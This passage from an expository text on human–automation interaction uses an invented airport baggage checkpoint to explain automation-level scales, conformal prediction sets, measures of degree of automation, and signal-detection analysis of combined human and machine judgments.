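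Proud and colleagues note that a level 5 for acting has different costs and training requirements from a level 5 for orienting, so averaging a profile's levels into one number would be hard to justify. NASA later created the Function-specific Level of Autonomy and Automation Tool for choosing such levels. *Methodology for prototyping increased levels of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions* (2009) describes the tool in work on a new crew vehicle.

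The two scales rank a shortened list of options differently. Sheridan and Verplank placed it at level 3, below a single suggestion, because a list leaves more of the choice to the person. The NASA engineers placed it at level 6 or 7, above a full ranking, because the person no longer sees what the computer left out. Both orderings are reasonable, and the better fit for a system depends on whether the person can still choose an option that is missing from the list.

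### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and policymakers often use three phrases instead of a scale. A **human in the loop** must approve a decision before it takes effect. A **human on the loop** watches the machine act by itself and can intervene. A **human out of the loop** cannot intervene.

On the ten-level scale, the person is in the loop up to level 5, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop at level 10. Levels 7 to 9 are ambiguous because the scale describes what the person learns after the action but not whether they can reverse it. NASA's scale for acting is clearer. Its first three levels keep the person in the loop, levels 4 to 7 allow a veto or an override, and level 8 allows neither.

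Kaber and Endsley use "out of the loop" much more broadly, for any operator who is no longer in direct, real-time control, including one who only accepts or rejects a computer's actions. A screener who must approve every label before the conveyor moves is in the loop in the ordinary sense but out of the loop in theirs. The ordinary sense describes formal authority, whereas Kaber and Endsley are concerned with whether the operator stays involved enough to notice a problem and take over.

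Their example is an airliner that crashed on take-off at Detroit in 1987, killing all but one of the people on board. The crew had not set the flaps and slats correctly, and the automatic warning system they relied on failed. They had full authority to check the settings themselves but did not.

The difference between required and optional approval also affects how much autonomy people say they will accept. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked software developers at Microsoft where they did and did not want AI in their work. They sorted 1,535 answers from 448 developers into five levels:

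- AI has no role.
- AI makes suggestions.
- AI does work that takes effect only after the developer signs off.
- AI decides and acts unless the developer vetoes it.
- AI decides and acts with minimal human involvement.

Most developers accepted AI that produced work under their oversight. Those who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI act on their behalf, while those who identified more strongly with a task were less likely to let it make decisions. Demanding tasks made developers more willing to delegate decisions.

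Choudhuri and colleagues chose a single scale over separate levels for each stage so that they could compare very different kinds of work. Their findings describe the stated preferences of a small share of the 8,000 developers they contacted, and do not show which arrangement produces better results. The findings do suggest that operators who are accountable for a classification may resist a machine that acts before they approve.

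### Narrowing the labels to a few

A machine at level 3 needs a rule for deciding which labels to keep. If it always showed the best two, the second label would be a distraction on an easy bag, and the right label might be third on a hard one. **Conformal prediction** is a statistical method that adjusts the length of the list to the difficulty of the item. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, explain that it can turn any method of predicting a label into one that produces a set of labels, called the **prediction set**. The user chooses the probability that this set contains the true label, which is called its **coverage**.

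The procedure in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) starts with a trained classifier that gives every label a confidence between 0 and 1. The designers choose an acceptable error rate, α. They also need a calibration set of *m* items whose true labels they know and which they did not use to train the classifier. The method then has three steps.

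1. For each calibration item, subtract the classifier's confidence in the true label from 1. The result is the item's conformal score, which is high when the classifier gave the right answer little credit.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position *k* = ⌈(*m* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the cutoff, a quantile of the calibration scores.
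3. For a new item, compute 1 minus the confidence for every possible label, and keep the labels whose scores are at or below the cutoff.

Suppose the airport calibrates its software on nine bags and accepts an error rate of α = 0.2. The scores of the true labels, from lowest to highest, are 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.30, 0.41, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.92. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, the cutoff is the eighth score, 0.70. The next bag to arrive is the one with the knife behind the cheese.

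| Label | Classifier's confidence | Conformal score | Kept? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Harmless | 0.45 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Blade | 0.35 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Other banned item | 0.12 | 0.88 | No |
| Gun | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |
| Explosive | 0.03 | 0.97 | No |

A machine at level 4 would have wrongly suggested "harmless", the label with the highest confidence. The prediction set contains the right answer, but the screener still has to find it. If the airport wanted a lower error rate of 10%, the cutoff would move to the ninth score, 0.92, and the set would also include "other banned item", because greater coverage requires longer lists.

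The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new bag comes from the same source as the nine calibration bags, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the lowest eight, and in that case the method keeps the true label. In general, if no two scores are equal,

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*m* + 1).

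The argument holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or its confidence figures are not true probabilities, though a poor classifier produces longer lists.

The guarantee averages over possible calibration sets as well as over bags. An airport has only one calibration set, and if that set is small, the actual coverage may be far from the target. According to Straitouri and colleagues' formula, coverage in the nine-bag example has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points around its mean of 80%. With 999 calibration bags, the standard deviation would be about 1.3 points.

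When the base rate is low, high coverage can be as misleading as high reliability. At the invented checkpoint, a machine that always gave a set containing only "harmless" would have 99% coverage but omit the right label for every dangerous bag. Designers can avoid this by calibrating each category separately, provided they have enough examples of each. They must also calibrate on bags like the ones the machine will classify.

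### Choosing from a prediction set

The coverage of the machine's list does not by itself show that people choose better with the list than without it. A short list makes the choice easier but is more likely to omit the true label. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues therefore searched for the error rate that would make the person's final answers most accurate, rather than fixing it in advance.

They predicted those answers from a record of how often the person confuses each label with the others. Suppose a screener working alone labels bags containing a blade "blade" 60% of the time, "harmless" 25% of the time, and something else the remaining 15%. If the list contains only "blade" and "harmless", the model predicts that the screener will label 60 / (60 + 25), or about 71%, of these bags correctly. The model assumes that removing labels does not change how likely the screener is to choose one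 remaining label relative to another.

In simulations based on real human answers, people using the system made about 80% fewer errors than people working alone. However, no one had actually chosen from the lists, so the result depended on the model of how people choose.

Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez then ran a study, reported in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), in which 2,751 people assigned noisy photographs to one of 16 categories. Participants who had to choose from the set were more accurate than those who were free to give another answer.

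Letting people choose a label outside the set helps only those who can tell when the set is wrong. If the set contains the true label 95% of the time, someone who goes outside it on randomly chosen items will get at least 95% of those items wrong. To benefit, a person must recognise most of the faulty sets and then find the right label outside them, a skill people don't need when they are restricted to the set.

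The restriction also gives the machine more authority than level 3 suggests. The screener decides freely if the set contains all five labels, but has no choice if it contains only "harmless". In that case the machine has in effect classified the bag, even though a person presses the button. The machine's authority therefore varies from bag to bag with the number of labels in the set, although the rule stays the same.

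The strongest objection to compulsory sets is that they sometimes force a person who knows the right answer to give a wrong one. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm, which occurs when someone would have classified an item correctly alone but misclassifies it with the system.

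Average accuracy can hide such cases. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 items, 50 sets omit the true label, and the person alone would have labeled 30 of those 50 items correctly. If the shorter lists prevent 100 errors on the other items, accuracy rises by seven percentage points, even though the machine causes 30 errors the person would not have made alone.

The method in the 2024 paper limits harm to a rate the designer chooses. The researchers assume that a person who picks the true label from a long list would also pick it from a shorter list that contains it. Under this assumption, harm occurs only when the person would have been right without help and the shorter list omits the true label. Before deploying the system, designers can use people's unaided answers to estimate how often this would happen.

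Nobody can verify that assumption directly, because the same person cannot judge the same item for the first time under two conditions. An experiment can test a weaker version, which concerns only how often people succeed on average. The weaker assumption yields a range for the rate of harm instead of a single figure, and the researchers found that the range was often wide.

When the method was applied to two sets of human answers about noisy photographs, every system that restricted people's choices caused some harm. The most accurate system exceeded a harm limit of 1%, so a designer must give up some accuracy to stay within that limit.

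The study treated all errors as equally bad, but at a checkpoint some are worse than others. A screener who clearly sees a gun should not have to choose between "blade" and "harmless". The airport could keep "gun" and "explosive" in every set, which would make the sets longer, or let the screener override the set in an emergency. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues accept that experts should be able to switch such a system off in extreme circumstances. The experiment with 2,751 people supports compulsory sets when the aim is average accuracy, but it is weaker evidence for them when one kind of error is far worse than the rest.

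*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee. Varying the length of the list therefore seems to help, perhaps because a longer list signals that the prediction is less certain and the item needs more care.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) are more doubtful in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. They argue that it is unclear how a coverage guarantee relates to decision makers' goals, and they compare prediction sets with calibrated probabilities, which match how often the predicted outcomes occur. At the checkpoint, a set containing "blade" and "harmless" does not show whether the chance of a blade is 35% or 60%, but a screener needs that number to weigh a missed knife against a wasted search. Displaying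 a calibrated probability beside each label would supply it, though the screener would still have to use it well.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from single classifications to tasks where people make a series of decisions. It finds that restricting the available actions can again let people using the system outperform both people alone and the machine alone.

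*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) considers decisions whose outcome depends on the action taken. A screener's label doesn't change whether a bag holds a knife, so one set of possible labels is enough. But a warship's crew choosing between warning an aircraft and firing at it faces different possible outcomes for each action. The framework therefore defines a separate potential outcome for every action and assigns a value to each combination of action and outcome.

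## Degree of automation: measuring the machine's total share

A system's levels at the four stages together form its **profile**. The **degree of automation** reduces this profile to a rank or a number, so that researchers can say that one system is more automated than another or plot operators' performance against the amount of automation.

### What an average hides

Two checkpoint designs can have opposite profiles on NASA's eight-level scale. The first is at level 6 for observing and orienting and level 2 for deciding and acting. Its software filters the images and interprets what remains, while the screener chooses the label and steers the bag. The second design reverses these levels. The screener searches and interprets the image, then the software narrows down the labels, moves the bag and lets the screener call it back.

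Both designs average level 4, but they fail in different ways. A knife gets past the first design if the filter hides it, and past the second if the conveyor releases the bag before the screener objects. Showing the full image would help in the first case, and slowing the conveyor would help in the second. The airport can't tell from the average which change to make. The average also doesn't describe how either design acts, because at level 4 for acting the computer waits a fixed time for a veto, and neither design does that.

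*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) similarly concludes that the benefit of dividing control between a person and a machine depends on the circumstances and on how designers split the task, and that automating whatever they can is a poor rule that may do harm.

Some evidence also suggests that operators want uneven profiles. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) built interfaces for supervising a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. One kept the automation at NASA's level 4 throughout, and another at level 6. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario that grew more urgent in three steps, and neither level was clearly better in every situation. The researchers then designed a mixed version that gathers and interprets sensor data at level 6 but proposes actions at level 4. It carries out routine manoeuvres without approval,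 but waits for approval or the end of a veto period before taking safety-critical actions.

Two more experts evaluated the mixed version. Across the evaluations, experts favoured different levels for different steps. Four experts is a very small sample, and they gave opinions about interfaces. Van Tuijn and colleagues say they have not yet fully tested the advantages they expect from the mixed design.

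### Ranking systems by degree

Human factors researchers often compare degrees of automation with an ordinal measure, which puts systems in order without saying how far apart they are. It relies on three postulates, each of which assumes that everything else is equal:

- A higher level at the same stage is more automation.
- A later stage at the same level is more automation.
- Higher levels at a greater number of stages are therefore more automation.

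Comparing two systems can then produce four cases. The table illustrates them with checkpoint software whose level of automation at each stage is manual, low or high.

| Case | System A | System B | More automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different levels, same stage | Suggests a label (low decision) | Imposes a label (high decision) | B |
| Different stages, same level | Calculates the chance of a prohibited item (high analysis) | Imposes a label (high decision) | B |
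| Later stage and higher level | Estimates only an object's density (low analysis) | Imposes a label (high decision) | B |
| Later stage but lower level | Calculates the chance of a prohibited item (high analysis) | Suggests a label (low decision) | No ranking |

In the last case, system B is ahead on stage and system A is ahead on level. Ranking them would require knowing how many steps up in level are worth one step later in the process. That requires a scale with meaningful distances, and no such scale exists for stages and levels together.

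The gap has mattered little for research so far. A meta-analysis used the ordinal measure to combine 18 experiments, none of which compared systems that it could not rank. It ranked manual work 0 and gave the other conditions in each experiment higher ranks as automation increased. This was enough to show that higher degrees of automation generally went with better routine performance and worse performance after a failure. The ranks are comparable only within an experiment, so a system ranked 3 in one experiment may be less automated than a system ranked 2 in another.

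The postulate about later stages is the most debatable. It requires treating "high" analysis and "high" decision selection as the same level, although the machine does quite different things at the two stages. It also assumes that the machine contributes more by choosing a label than by working out what is in the bag. A screener who struggles to interpret the images but finds the label obvious once they have done so might disagree.

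### The weighted share of subtasks

Wei, Macwan and Wieringa (1998), in *A Quantitative Measure for Degree of Automation*, proposed a number instead of a rank. Lecture slides from TU Delft, where Wei and Wieringa worked, give the formula as the load of the automated tasks divided by the load of all tasks:

DofA = Σ *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of subtask *i*, and *a*ᵢ is 1 if a machine performs the subtask and 0 if a person does. The score runs from 0 for manual work to 1 for full automation. *Toward an objective measure of automation for the electric grid* (Haass, Warrender and colleagues, 2015) describes an equivalent calculation, one minus the manual share. However, its printed equation sets the variable to 1 for automated tasks before subtracting, so it gives the manual share if applied literally.

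The weights can represent three different things:

- **Task effect on the system** is how much the subtask matters to the system's performance.
- **Task demand load** is how much the subtask objectively requires of a person. TU Delft's *Cyber Ergonomics Mental Load* expresses it as the time the subtask requires divided by the time available, which analysts can estimate from a task analysis or a simulation.
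- **Task mental load** is how hard the person has to work. It comes from performance, physiological measurements or people's own ratings.

Suppose a screener at the invented checkpoint has six seconds for each image. Searching it takes 1.2 seconds, interpreting the shapes takes 2.4, choosing a label takes 1.8 and pressing the button takes 0.6. Dividing by six gives demand loads of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, or weights of 2, 4, 3 and 1 out of 10. A machine that performs only the analysis scores 0.4, one that makes only the decision scores 0.3, and a conveyor that performs only the action scores 0.1.

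The score leaves out the time the screener spends checking the machine's estimate, because the list contains only the subtasks of the original manual job. A score of 0.4 therefore does not mean a 40% saving in time. If the check takes a second, the machine saves 1.4 seconds per image instead of 2.4.

The formula also does not account for levels of automation, because it treats each subtask as either automatic or manual. The ordinal measure can distinguish between a machine that suggests a label, one that allows time for a veto and one that imposes its choice. The formula would give all three the same score if the analyst counted each as performing the decision.

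### Why the measures disagree

In the analysis-only system, the machine reports an 8% chance of a prohibited item and the screener chooses whether to stop the bag. In the decision-only system, the screener studies the image and enters the 8% estimate, and the machine compares it with the airport's threshold and imposes "stop" or "clear". The analysis-only system has the higher weighted share, 0.4 against 0.3, but the ordinal measure ranks the decision-only system higher because that system automates a later stage at the same level.

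The conflict arises because the demand weights measure how much work the machine takes off the screener, while the order of the stages reflects how close the machine's output is to the final result. Interpreting the image is more work than comparing a number with a threshold. But a screener who doubts the machine's 8% can still search the bag, while nobody reviews a label that the machine imposes. An airport should care more about the work when calculating how many screeners it needs, and more about the label when deciding who is responsible for a missed knife.

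Different weights can remove the disagreement. If the airport weights the stages by their effect on the system and judges that the decision matters most, it might give them weights of 1, 3, 5 and 1 out of 10.

| Automated stages | Score with demand weights | Score with effect weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| Analysis only | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Decision only | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Analysis and decision | 0.7 | 0.8 |

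The decision-only system now scores higher than the analysis-only one, as in the ordinal ranking. The system that automates both stages scores highest with either set of weights. If one system automates everything that another does and more, any positive weights will give it a higher score, and the ordinal measure will also rank it higher. Real systems are often built up this way, since software that recommends a label has normally analysed the image first. The measures can conflict when each system automates a stage that the other leaves to the operator.

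The weighted share cannot reliably settle the case that the ordinal measure cannot rank, because the result depends on how much of the decision a suggested label counts for, and nobody has measured that. Suppose an analyst allows partial automation and uses the effect weights. High analysis would score 0.3. The suggestion would score 0.25 if the analyst counted it as half of the decision, but 0.35 if the analyst counted it as 70%, which would rank it above high analysis.

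### Load and performance at different scores

Wei and colleagues wanted the score to predict how a system would perform and how hard its operator would have to work. Wei and Wieringa report in *Transition Behavior of Mental Load and Performance When Automation Level Changes* that the earlier work found mental load fell linearly as the score rose. Performance followed a second-order curve, which in their experiments climbed and then levelled off.

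The transition study shows both patterns in a simulated plant of 12 connected units, or cells. Six students had to bring the cells' outputs to requested values while automatic controllers managed some cells. The score used demand weights. The students rated their own mental load, and performance was ten minus the system's error. The table gives the averages before any change in automation.

| Degree of automation | Mental load | Performance |
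|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.17 | 73.0 | 7.60 |
| 0.53 | 71.3 | 8.89 |
| 0.67 | 69.5 | 8.85 |
| 0.70 | 48.5 | 8.90 |
| 0.85 (first session) | 35.5 | 8.77 |
| 0.85 (later session) | 29.7 | 8.90 |

Wei and Wieringa fitted two equations to five of the points for each measure, where *D* is the degree of automation:

mental load = 88.11 − 48.99*D*

performance = 6.67 + 6.4*D* − 4.51*D*²

The second equation peaks at *D* = 6.4 / (2 × 4.51), or about 0.71, but measured performance barely varied between 0.53 and 0.85, so this peak should not be treated as the best degree of automation. It is clearer that the students gained a lot from the first large increase in automation and almost nothing from later ones, apart from having less to do.

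The line for mental load fits less well, explaining 57% of the variation. Load hardly changed between scores of 0.17 and 0.67, then dropped by 21 points between 0.67 and 0.70. These last two configurations have nearly the same score but automate different cells, so the drop may reflect a difference that a single score doesn't capture. Practice could also account for some of the drop, since the sessions took place in a fixed order.

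With the same cells automated, load still depended on what the operator had been doing before. Students who began at 0.17 reported a load of 73. In another session they began at 0.85, and the automation of most cells then failed, leaving them with the same 0.17 configuration. Wei and Wieringa calculated a load of 98 for the next three minutes, even though the students knew when the failure would come and which cells it would affect. Their load fell to 78 by the end of the session, close to what the line predicts for that score. The score therefore described the load of an operator who had settled in better than that of one who had just taken over.

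These students controlled a simulated plant and did not classify anything. A baggage screener's performance depends on recognising objects, so automating the same share of that work may have a different effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in a response to Kaber, doubt that such relationships could ever predict performance in complex systems. Models based on levels of automation need data that researchers mostly lack, and the two do not expect the field to find the resources to collect them. They also argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from their parts. They would rather study real systems and draw design principles from what they find.

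### Counting actions in a log

The weighted share has rarely been used in practice. Haass and colleagues reviewed the work that cites it and found no calculated score for any system in service, and only a few for simulations. They attribute this to the effort needed to find a weight for every subtask.

An alternative method for electricity control rooms needs no weights. Control systems already log what operators and machines do, so software can search the log for keywords that identify each kind of action. It then divides the number of machine actions in a short period by the total number of actions. Where the log has enough detail, the software can do this separately for each of the four stages, which preserves the profile of automation across them.

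Haass and colleagues tried the method on 31 days of records from a utility in the north-eastern United States. The level of automation was high and stable until a snowstorm on the ninth day, then swung repeatedly between high and low as automatic devices isolated faults and operators worked to restore power. These swings occurred with the same equipment throughout, and a fixed score for the control room would not have shown them. The logs had too little information to calculate separate levels for acquiring information or selecting decisions, so the researchers combined the stages.

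Counting actions gives every logged action the same weight, so no one has to choose weights. If a screener makes one judgment per bag and the conveyor makes one movement, the machine's share is one half. If the airport replaces the conveyor with one that logs three movements per bag, the share rises to three quarters, even though the screener's job has not changed.

Haass and colleagues also propose treating the four stage values as a vector and reporting its direction, which shows how the automation is distributed among the stages but not how much there is in total. A checkpoint with a value of 0.2 at every stage has the same direction as one with 0.9 at every stage, so a comparison also needs the vector's length.

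### Difficulty, leadership and authority

All these measures describe how a person and a machine share a task, but not how hard the task is. A machine that separates empty trays from full ones without any help scores 1 on the weighted share. Software that finds and interprets objects in a crowded suitcase but leaves the decision to a screener scores lower, even though its work is much harder.

The Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems framework (ALFUS), from a working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes an unmanned vehicle by its independence from people, the complexity of its mission and the complexity of its environment. Only independence resembles the degree of automation, so the other two add information that the degree leaves out. At a checkpoint, the complexity of the mission might mean the number of categories, and the complexity of the environment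 might mean how tightly travellers pack their bags. Neither changes the machine's share of the work, but both affect how often the machine makes mistakes.

The division of work may also have several dimensions. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each rated nine everyday or professional tasks, such as booking travel or managing money, and said how much of each an AI system should do. The paper distinguishes **execution**, how much of the task the AI performs, from **collaboration**, how much the person stays involved, and **leadership**, how much the AI directs the activity. It treats **authority**, the right to approve, review or override what the AI does, as a further consideration.

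Involvement does not seem to be simply the opposite of automation. After accounting for trust in the AI and other factors, Wheeler and colleagues did not find that people who thought a task needed more collaboration wanted the AI to do less of it. People who wanted the AI to take more of a lead did want it to do more. In the written answers, about a quarter asked the AI both to help them and to carry out work itself.

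The case for separate dimensions is still tentative. Wheeler and colleagues inferred them from these patterns and did not test statistically whether the answers fall into distinct groups. Leadership and execution were related, so they are not independent. Authority has the least support, since fewer than 9% of the written answers explicitly reserved approval, review or the final decision for the person. The survey asked about imagined situations, and people's preferences may change after they see an AI system make a mistake.

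## Combining the judgments of a human and a machine

When a machine frames part of an image, reports a probability or suggests a label, the screener still examines the bag. The airport then has two judgments of the same bag but needs one decision. Because the screener and the machine sometimes miss different items, they could do better together than either does alone. Whether they do depends on how often they make the same mistakes and on how the screener responds when they disagree.

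### Sensitivity as a number

Researchers commonly measure sensitivity with **d′** ("d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) = 0. Nine tenths of it lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so z(0.9) = 1.28 and, by symmetry, z(0.1) = −1.28. Someone who guesses stops the same share of dangerous and harmless bags, and so has a d′ of 0. At the invented checkpoint:

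screener: d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.10) = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12

machine: d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.10) = 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56

The formula assumes that the evidence for the two categories follows normal curves of equal width, so d′ is the distance between their centres, wherever the threshold lies. A screener with a lower threshold who stopped 20% of harmless bags would find 90% of the prohibited items and still have a d′ of 2.12. The machine achieves that hit rate with half as many false alarms.

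The machine's hit and false-alarm rates are plausible for current equipment. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports hit rates of 75% to 90% and false-alarm rates of 6% to 20% for modern explosives detectors.

Reliability is a poor substitute for d′, partly because it depends on base rates and on how often an aid answers "uncertain". The four aids in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (Swanson, 2010) all had a d′ of 2. The one that always gave a definite answer was right in 84% of cases. The other three could answer "uncertain", and their definite answers were right 90%, 94% or 96% of the time.

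### The best possible pair

Suppose the screener and the machine each report the strength of their evidence as a number. For harmless bags the numbers average 0, and for bags with a prohibited item they average *d*₁ for the screener and *d*₂ for the machine. Each number has a standard deviation of 1 for both kinds of bag. The combined judgment is a weighted sum of the two numbers, with weights *w*₁ for the screener and *w*₂ for the machine.

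The average total for dangerous bags exceeds the average for harmless ones by *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂. If the two judges' errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of √(*w*₁² + *w*₂²), so the pair's sensitivity is

d′ = (*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂) / √(*w*₁² + *w*₂²).

This is largest when each judge's weight is proportional to that judge's own d′, which gives

d′ = √(*d*₁² + *d*₂²) = √(2.12² + 2.56²),

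or about 3.33 with unrounded values. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, such a pair would find 98 of the 100 prohibited items. Alternatively, it could find 90 of them, as the machine does alone, with about 200 false alarms instead of 990. The exact weights matter little, since equal weights would give 3.31.

Independence means that, among bags of the same kind, the screener's error on a bag provides no clue to the machine's error. This is unlikely to hold at a checkpoint, because both work from the same X-ray image and a knife seen edge-on behind a laptop is hard for either to recognise. If the errors have a correlation of *r*, the best possible sensitivity becomes

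d′ = √[(*d*₁² + *d*₂² − 2*r* *d*₁*d*₂) / (1 − *r*²)].

| Correlation between errors | d′ with the best weights | d′ with weights that ignore the correlation |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.25 | 2.99 | 2.98 |
| 0.50 | 2.74 | 2.73 |
| 0.75 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the pair loses more than three quarters of its advantage over the machine. At about 0.83, the best weight for the screener's judgment is zero. If the screener wrongly treats the two judgments as independent, the pair performs worse than the machine alone once the correlation passes about 0.70.

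### Combining two yes-or-no answers

Many machines report only "stop" or "clear". If the invented screener and machine judge each bag separately and their errors are independent, the 10,000 bags divide as follows.

| Machine | Screener | Bags with a prohibited item | Harmless bags | Share with a prohibited item |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stop | Stop | 72 | 99 | 42% |
| Stop | Clear | 18 | 891 | 2.0% |
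| Clear | Stop | 8 | 891 | 0.9% |
| Clear | Clear | 2 | 8,019 | 0.02% |

Searching every bag that either the human or the machine would stop finds 98 prohibited items, with 1,881 needless searches. Searching only when both would stop the bag finds 72, with 99 needless searches. The two rules have nearly the same d′, about 2.9, so the choice between them depends mainly on how bad a miss is compared with a needless search. If the airport considers a miss as bad as 200 needless searches, it should search whenever either would stop the bag. If a miss is only as bad as 20, it should require agreement. At 80, it should follow the machine in every disagreement. This finds 18 more items than requiring agreement, enough to justify the 891 extra needless searches. Also searching the bags that only the human would stop would add another 891 needless searches but find only eight more items, which is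 too few to justify them.

A screener who sees the machine's answer first can do better than any of these rules. After "stop", weak evidence of a knife should be enough to justify a search, and after "clear", the screener should require stronger evidence. Researchers call this the contingent criterion model because the screener's criterion, or threshold, depends on the machine's answer. It beats a fixed rule because a screener who sees an unmistakable gun can still search the bag after a "clear".

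### How far people fall short of the ideal

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (2017), Bartlett and McCarley compared people's use of an aid with seven such strategies. They recruited 113 people for three experiments and asked them to imagine they were geologists sorting a fictional mineral. Each image contained random blue and orange dots, and each dot had a 52% chance of being blue in a "blue" image and a 48% chance in an "orange" one. Participants judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that had a d′ of 3 and was right 93% of the time. They knew the aid's accuracy, saw its answer before the image, and learned after each trial whether they had been right.

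Bartlett and McCarley used each person's unaided d′ and the aid's d′ to predict what each strategy would achieve. The middle column below shows the strategies applied to the invented checkpoint, assuming independent errors. The entry for the contingent criterion also assumes that targets and harmless items are equally common and that both kinds of error are equally bad. The last column gives the experimental results.

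| Strategy | d′ at the checkpoint | Prediction minus people's actual d′ in the dot task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weight each judge's evidence by sensitivity | 3.33 | 1.00 |
| Weight both judges' evidence equally | 3.31 | 0.92 |
| Shift the threshold optimally after each answer from the aid | 3.03 | 0.69 |
| Report a target if either judge does | 2.93 | 0.46 |
| Always follow the better judge | 2.56 | 0.29 |
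| In a disagreement, follow the aid with a probability equal to its reliability | 2.51 | 0.11 |
| In a disagreement, flip a coin | 2.32 | −0.27 |

The aid raised people's d′ by 0.54 on average. But their d′ was still a full point below the ideal, and they would have gained more by copying the aid every time. Only the coin flip did clearly worse than people using the aid.

In two of the experiments, the aid reported the strength of its evidence as well as a colour, as in "Orange 2.14". This should have shown people when to overrule it, but they did no better than those who saw only a colour. One experiment strengthened the incentives by awarding points for correct answers and deducting them for errors, but this did not clearly improve performance either.

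Matching the aid's reliability came closest to people's overall sensitivity, but it did not fit how their answers shifted after "orange" and "blue". Two other explanations fitted about equally well. People may have moved their threshold in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, or each person may have deferred to the aid at a fixed rate, with rates spread evenly from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley lean towards the threshold explanation because it attributes one consistent habit to everyone, and because people are known to adjust their thresholds too little when base rates or payoffs change.

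In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a 2020 conference talk, McCarley reported that people paired with an automated aid were substantially less efficient than pairs of people, so working with a partner does not seem to be the whole problem.

### The same test with baggage images

*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley, 2022) repeated the comparison with colour X-ray images of bags. Participants judged whether each bag contained a knife, with or without a 93%-reliable aid that displayed its answer as text. Across three experiments, the researchers varied when the answer appeared, how sure participants could be about the target they were looking for, and how common targets were.

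Performance was similar in all three experiments and closest to the coin-flip strategy, so people used the aid even less efficiently than in the dot task. At the invented checkpoint, this strategy would give a hit rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The airport would find five fewer prohibited items than if the machine decided alone.

Zhou obtained a better result in the simulated subway checkpoint, with an aid whose d′ was also 2.56. Six students who received yes-or-no alarms from the aid reached a sensitivity about 11% above its own, or roughly 2.8. Zhou puts most participants' unaided d′ at around 2, and an ideal combination of such a person with the aid would reach about 3.25. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, particularly as the same six fell well below the aid's sensitivity when its messages were graded. Zhou also excluded a participant for being less accurate than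 the aid, assuming he had misunderstood or ignored the instructions. The findings of Boskemper and colleagues would lead one to expect participants to do worse than the aid, so this exclusion may have made the combination look better than it was.

### False alarms and misses by the aid

An aid's effect depends on more than its d′, because operators respond differently to its two kinds of error. **Compliance** is the tendency to act when the aid gives an alarm, and **reliance** is the tendency not to act when it gives none. In principle, compliance should follow the share of alarms that are correct, which is 8% for the invented machine, and reliance should follow the share of non-alarms that are correct, which is 99.9%.

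Operators do not fully separate compliance with an aid's alarms from reliance on its silence. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that an aid's misses reduced only reliance, but its false alarms reduced both. Yet an aid that gives false alarms because its threshold is lenient misses few targets, so operators have reason to trust its silence more. Perhaps operators form a single opinion of the aid, and false alarms damage it more than misses do because they are easier to notice.

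The finding weakens the case for a lenient threshold. If the false alarms lead operators to ignore true alarms (the "cry wolf" effect), operators will still miss some of the extra targets the machine finds.

Other experiments qualify these findings. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) found that misses also hurt performance and that accepting more false alerts could be justified. *On the relation between reliance and compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) found that compliance was relatively stable and unaffected by irrelevant information, which is closer to the theoretical ideal. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2018) found no sign in a baggage task that cautious operators prefer a cautious aid.

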